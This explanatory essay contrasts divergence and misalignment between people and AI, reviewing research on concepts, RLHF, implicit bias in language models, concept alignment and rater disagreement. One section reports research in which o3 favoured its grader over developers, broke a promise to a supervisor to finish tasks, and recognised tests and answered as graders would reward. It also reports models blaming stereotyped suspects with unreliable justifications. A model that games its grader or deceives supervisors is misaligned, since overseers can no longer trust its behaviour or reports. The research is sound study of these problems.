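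Participants were mostly unaware of this. They tended to guess that about two-thirds of people would agree with them, whether the true figure was close to zero or as high as 80 per cent. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and the results showed similar numbers of versions. Most people agreed that seals are slippery, but they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

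Some of the variety that Marti and colleagues found may come from general habits of comparison rather than from a dozen different ideas of what a penguin is. In the same data, 55 per cent thought a seal was more like a penguin than like a whale. They may have been comparing where the animals live, while the rest compared what kind of animal they are. Duan and Lupyan (2023), in *Divergence in Word Meanings and its Consequence for Communication*, found that some people compare things by kind much more than others do. Among 80 participants, those who did so for animals also tended to do so for objects such as trains and vases, with a correlation of 0.33.

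Duan and Lupyan also tested whether the differences affect communication. They asked 48 people to give three one-word clues for each of 20 words and 154 others to guess the words. Pairs with more similar habits of comparison guessed more successfully, but the effect was small, with a confidence interval that reached zero, and it appeared mainly in pairs who relied heavily on kinds. Unlike people in a conversation, the players couldn't ask each other questions. In Neuroscience News' *Why We Disagree So Often*, Celeste Kidd, who led the Marti study, suggests asking "What do you mean?" before a dispute escalates. This is harder with words like "fairness" or "freedom" because, as Scientific American's *People Have Very Different Understandings of Even the Simplest Words* points out, people can't look at these things together as they can look at a penguin.

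The two studies show that hidden differences in concepts are common and may make communication slightly harder. Neither measured whether such differences keep real disputes going.

### The cost of finding out

Misalignment is harder to detect than divergence because it shows only in a pattern of answers. Oktar and colleagues give the example of a lender who gets advice from a stranger called Logan on how much to lend to customers. The lender can compare Logan's recommendations across a range of credit scores to see how he thinks loan size should relate to credit score. The sums below are invented.

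| Credit score | Lender's own choice | Logan's advice |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | £5,000 | £20,000 |
| 600 | £10,000 | £15,000 |
| 650 | £12,500 | £12,500 |
| 700 | £15,000 | £10,000 |
| 800 | £20,000 | £5,000 |

If the first customer has a score of 650, Logan seems to agree with the lender completely. Only his recommendations for other customers show that he lends less as the score rises. The number of recommendations needed grows quickly with the number of factors. With five factors at four levels each, a complete comparison would take 1,024 recommendations. Even a complete comparison would not show why Logan differs. He may misunderstand credit scores, or he may want to help people whom banks turn away.

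People who know each other well can use their own way of thinking as a shortcut to understanding each other's. Oktar and colleagues think this works much less well with a credit-scoring algorithm. It can also fail between people. Teachers, for example, are better at spotting a pupil's factual errors than at noticing that the pupil pictures blood circulation without the lungs. Oktar and colleagues also warn in the draft that, in larger groups, people may sort others into camps by opinion and assume that everyone in a camp thinks alike, so an attempt to understand a disagreement could end in stereotypes.

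### Advice, algorithms and matters of opinion

Oktar and colleagues hypothesize that misalignment could help explain three other findings about how people respond to disagreement, but they report no experiments of their own testing these explanations.

In studies of advice, people who see someone else's estimate usually stay too close to their own. Misalignment might contribute if people infer how an adviser sees the problem and discount advice when the adviser seems to see it differently. Other researchers have suggested that people stay too close because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's, sample information in a biased way, or want to be right. The misalignment hypothesis seems weakest when someone sees only one estimate from a stranger, because there is no pattern to learn from. Marti and colleagues found that people tend to assume strangers think like them, which would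 not lead them to discount the estimate. A fair test would keep the size of the disagreement fixed and vary whether the adviser's earlier answers followed the participant's pattern.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Oktar and colleagues propose that a strange mistake makes people suspect that the algorithm represents the problem differently, and they write that the literature shows "exactly this pattern". That claim is too strong, because the experiments they cite show only that people lose confidence after errors, which could also happen because people expect machines to be perfect. An experimenter could separate these explanations by comparing two algorithms whose errors are equal in number and size, but only one of which makes the kind of errors people make.

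The last hypothesis is about why people keep their views when they know that many others disagree. In earlier research by Oktar and Lombrozo, roughly 90 per cent of people did not question their views after thinking about disagreement in society. Some people dismiss such disagreement by calling the question subjective, perhaps because people represent it in such different ways. A simpler explanation is that they notice only that answers vary, not the representations behind them. Some may also find "it's subjective" a convenient way to end an argument. The results of Marti and colleagues create a difficulty here too, because if people don't notice how much concepts vary, that variation can't lead them to call a question subjective. The hypothesis would have to be about the variation people perceive. Marti and colleagues did find that concepts of politicians varied more than concepts of animals,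 as the hypothesis might predict, but they didn't ask anyone which topics were subjective.

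## What does the distinction imply for training AI on the judgments of people who disagree?

Developers train most chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. Oktar and colleagues point out that this reduces divergence. The reward depends only on the answers, so a model can satisfy its raters while representing the subject very differently from them. They add that the training also makes misalignment harder to notice, because people notice it through a pattern of diverging answers and the model has learned not to diverge.

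Suppose, for example, that the lender pays Logan only when his advice matches the lender's choice. Logan could come to see credit scores as the lender does, or he could keep thinking that people with low scores should get the larger loans but learn to predict the lender's choice and recommend that. Either way, he would give the same advice about every customer the lender checks.

Oktar and colleagues warned in the draft that such misalignment could be undetectable, because training had left models "incapable of expressing divergence". The journal version says only that training discourages divergence and so makes misalignment harder to detect. A new footnote adds that RLHF may align a model with people in some respects, such as which answers are valuable, but not in others, such as the associations it makes.

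The weaker claim is easier to defend, but it still depends on what raters reward. Raters judge the answer rather than its subject, so someone who opposes vaccine mandates can still prefer a reply that argues for them well. RLHF removes divergence about vaccines only if raters mark down replies they disagree with, which they probably do sometimes. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, cite research in which AI systems tended to echo their users' views on contested subjects.

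### Hidden associations

The main example in the disagreement paper is an experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023). As Oktar and colleagues describe it, the experimenters wrote pairs of ambiguous crime stories that differed only in the race and gender of two suspects. Language models consistently blamed the member of the stereotyped group, such as a Black man rather than a white woman, and then justified the choice with irrelevant details. This is good evidence that the models' explanations were unreliable. But a verdict on a suspect is a judgment, so the experiment found a divergence in judgments that training had failed to remove. Any bias in the models' representations is inferred from that divergence.

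Sucholutsky later co-wrote a broader study with Bai, Wang and Griffiths, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), which first appeared as *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024). They adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. In their version, a model receives a shuffled list of words, half about careers and half about family, and attaches a man's or a woman's name to each. The score is:

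bias = share of career words given a man's name + share of family words given a woman's name − 1

A model that gave 6 of 7 career words to Ben and 5 of 7 family words to Julia would score 0.57. A score of 0 means no lean either way, and 1 means every pairing fits the stereotype. The researchers tested 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health and found significant bias in the expected direction on 15, although the models showed little bias when questioned openly. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same contrast in models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

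Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave the test to newer models, using the 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias. They ran it with and without reasoning, meaning the intermediate steps a model writes out before answering. The percentages below are their average scores, converted to the share of words paired as the stereotype predicts, with 50 per cent being neutral.

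| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 (71%) | 0.13 (57%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 (79%) | 0.18 (59%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 (76%) | 0.49 (75%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 (73%) | 0.46 (73%) |

Reasoning greatly reduced the bias of the OpenAI and Anthropic models and made no significant difference to the other two. The OpenAI comparison is between two separate models, so something other than reasoning may have contributed. Apsel and Jones then tried words such as "cause", which is neutral in itself but usually appears near bad things like damage and illness. Reasoning did not weaken these associations, so it doesn't seem to switch off associations in general. In the bias tests, the models may have recognised a stereotype and corrected their answers while the association remained, which is what Oktar and his co-authors would fear.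 The association may also have mattered less once the models had thought about the question. The word-pairing score measures behaviour, so it would fall in either case.

### Models that please their grader

A grader is whatever scores a model's outputs, whether a person or a program. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied models that do what they think the grader rewards rather than what their developers want. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers needed a case in which the motives would lead to different behaviour.

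To change what models believed, the researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted and never showed a model obeying, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured how far their code shifted towards the grader's preference.

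They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. When the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and leadership wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent when the preferences were reversed. The early version's rates were 40 and 24 per cent.

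The researchers also tested the method on models whose motives they knew because they had trained each one to please a particular party. The method identified the right party in most cases, though a model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

This supports part of the argument about RLHF. Rewarding the right outputs doesn't determine why a model produces them, and more training can strengthen the wrong reason. But this was a single o3 run, meant to improve the model's capabilities, and it included no safety training. The grader in the documents was an automated code checker, not a group of human raters. Nobody has shown with this method that RLHF makes models please their raters in the same way.

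Højmark and colleagues also didn't compare representations. They define reward-seeking partly by whether a model represents its grader, but they measure it by behaviour. Changing a model's belief and observing its behaviour gives stronger evidence about its reasons than a list of word pairs, but that evidence is still indirect. They cite more direct evidence from Anthropic. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, altering the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour. Developers can therefore sometimes detect what a model does not express, but neither result measures how similar its representations are to a person's.

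### Letting models disagree

Oktar and colleagues propose that researchers look for ways to train models to express divergence while keeping them usable. They compare the present situation to the "spiral of silence", a political science theory about people who keep unpopular opinions to themselves. They offer no training method but suggest learning from research on negotiation and on how people voice disagreement in conversation.

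Asking a model whether it could be wrong may reveal some divergence. *Could you be wrong* (2025) tests that question as a prompt, and ChatGPT responded by immediately pointing out the bias in its own word associations. But this reply is also a product of training, and a model that tends to agree with users may report a bias because the question suggests there is one.

The same difficulty threatens the whole proposal, because a model rewarded for disagreeing may learn to disagree in whatever way raters like. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognised a test of whether they favoured graders over users, and chose the users because they expected graders to reward that. In a fair test of the proposal, researchers would plant a known misalignment in a model, train one copy to express divergence, leave another unchanged, and ask people who saw only the answers to find the misalignment.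 If people did no better with the trained copy, the proposal would have failed at its main purpose. It would also count against the proposal if users found that copy too tiresome to use.

### Concepts before values

The authors also want models to express divergence because it could help with value alignment, since what an agent can value depends on what it can conceive of. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea for inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers what people want from what they do. Standard methods assume that people know how their surroundings work, so someone who stood in a bike lane without noticing it would seem to want a bicycle to hit them.

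A standard observer estimates only R, the rewards a person is pursuing. Rane and colleagues add T̃, the person's own simplified picture of the world, and estimate the two together:

P(R, T̃ | path) ∝ P(path | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

Their example is Alice, who wants coffee and can go to a bakery or a fast-food restaurant. The numbers here are invented. Alice picks her favourite 95 per cent of the time when she thinks she can reach both. One day there is a bakery on an open street, and she goes there. On two other days the only way to a bakery is through an unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Two observers start undecided about which she prefers. One takes for granted that she knows she can walk through the building, and puts the chance that she prefers the bakery at 5 per cent. The other thinks it as likely as not that she doesn't know, and puts the chance at 91 per cent.

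Rane and colleagues also give a bound on how much worse the first observer's plans could turn out:

gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × d

Here γ is the weight on future rewards, R_max is the size of the largest reward, and d is the greatest mismatch between how the world works and how the person thinks it works. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the bound 110 times larger. A bound shows only how large the error could be, so the researchers also simulated walkers in three small mazes, some of whom overlooked gaps in the walls. In the hardest case, a walker reached its preferred goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard method confidently picked the wrong goal as the walker's preferred one, while the joint method picked the right one.

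They then showed the same paths to 100 people. In the hardest case, 70 per cent identified the preferred goal, and in the other three at least 98 per cent did. Participants knew from the instructions that walkers might overlook the gaps, so the study shows that people can use this information, but not that they would think of it unprompted.

The title claims more than the model shows. The successful observer doesn't share Alice's picture of the city, since it represents the building as unlocked and infers that she doesn't know this. It needs an accurate model of her concepts but doesn't need to have similar ones, and Alice arguably lacks a fact rather than a concept. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) draw on philosophy and cognitive science to argue more broadly that machines and people should align their concepts before their values.

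The narrower result still matters for RLHF. If a rater prefers an answer because she missed an error in it, a system that treats her rating only as evidence of what she wants will learn that people like the error.

### Raters who disagree with each other

The published paper barely discusses disagreement among the people whose judgments a model learns from. In the draft, Oktar and colleagues note that the variance of a group's answers is enough to show divergence. That variance does not show misalignment, which is one reason people may resort to sorting others into camps.

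An invented example shows what variance leaves out. A chatbot's reply to someone who wants to stop taking a medicine says only that they should see a doctor. Two raters score how helpful it is from 1 to 10. Ana gives it 8 and Ben gives it 2, so the average is 5 and the variance is 9. Two further questions could reveal either of these situations:

| | Helpful? | Safe? | Answers the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
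| **They judge safety differently** | | | |
| Ana | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **They read "helpful" differently** | | | |
| Ana | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | 2 |

In the upper half, Ana and Ben both take "helpful" to mean safe, but Ben thinks waiting for an appointment is dangerous. Evidence about the medicine might settle their disagreement. In the lower half, Ana takes "helpful" to mean safe, while Ben takes it to mean that the reply answers the user's question. They agree about the reply, so the developer needs to write a better question for the raters. In both cases, a model trained on the average of their ratings would learn that the reply is mediocre, which neither of them thinks.

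Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend asking raters for their reasons as well as their scores, which would separate these two cases. They argue that disagreement is worth preserving when a task is complex or uncertain, or when it depends on knowledge that only some people have. This includes tasks with right answers, such as labelling medical data. In one example, an evaluator sees that someone could combine an AI system's output with other datasets to expose private information. Her colleagues miss this, and a majority vote discards her warning. Fazelpour and Fleisher don't want to preserve every minority view, and they would give less weight to a judgment that rests on poor evidence. Their distinction between judgments and justifications resembles the one between divergence and misalignment, but it comes mostly from epistemology and research on groups, and it is narrower because people can't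 always state what lies behind their judgments.

Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, come closer, though they don't cite the disagreement paper. They had five AI agents, all the same model with different instructions, decide whether to remove each of 600 posts from a collection about hate speech. Wawer and Chudziak then grouped the posts by whether the agents' written reasoning was similar and whether their decisions agreed. They compared these groups with how much human raters had disagreed about each post, on a scale from 0 to 1.

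| Agents' reasoning | Agents' decisions | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 118 | 0.35 |
| Similar | Agree | 24 | 0.64 |
| Different | Disagree | 382 | 0.75 |
| Similar | Disagree | 76 | 0.78 |

Wawer and Chudziak think that when agents reason alike about a post but decide differently, they are probably weighing values differently, and a person should handle the post. Human disagreement was highest for these posts, but only slightly higher than where the agents differed in both reasoning and decisions. Most of the difference in human disagreement came from the decisions alone, with an average of about 0.40 where the agents' decisions matched and 0.76 where they didn't. Sorting posts into four groups by reasoning and decisions flagged disputed posts better than using reasoning alone, but Wawer and Chudziak report no comparison with using decisions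 alone, so it is unclear how much reasoning added. Written reasoning is also an output, and similar texts may come from different representations.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, separate values from beliefs directly, which neither study above does. They used several language models to sort the premises of arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into facts, forecasts, definitions, causal beliefs and values. Guests who disagreed about human extinction or jobs differed mainly over forecasts and causes, while values and definitions played a larger part in disputes about AI companionship. In one comparison, a speaker accepted that an AI companion had reduced loneliness but disputed whether that kind of relief was the good people should be measuring. This sorting too only resembles the distinction drawn by Sucholutsky and co-authors, but it offers a way to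 tell which disputes evidence might settle, which the single category of misalignment does not. The method works only on the reasoning speakers express, and unstated premises, including about 43 per cent of the value premises, had to be inferred.

### Thinking with AI

Oktar and Sucholutsky apply their distinction in a later commentary on AI "thought partners", systems that help people reason through a problem. In *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships*, Oktar, Collins and colleagues (2025) want such systems to be aligned with users' representations and intentions, "rather than merely converging with their judgments". If a doctor had settled on the wrong diagnosis, a system that merely converged with the doctor's judgment would agree with it. To work out which assumption had led to the mistake, the system could represent the case as the doctor did, but it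 would also need a better representation of its own.

The commentary also warns that widespread use of the same system could make people's thinking more alike. If every official consulted one model, for example, policies might stop reflecting local needs and knowledge. Fitting each system to its user's representations might reduce this risk, but it might also entrench the user's existing beliefs. Oktar and colleagues suggest encouraging competition between developers and varying a system's role in discussions, so that it sometimes argues the opposite case. They acknowledge that measures to protect diversity of thought could become a way of controlling it.
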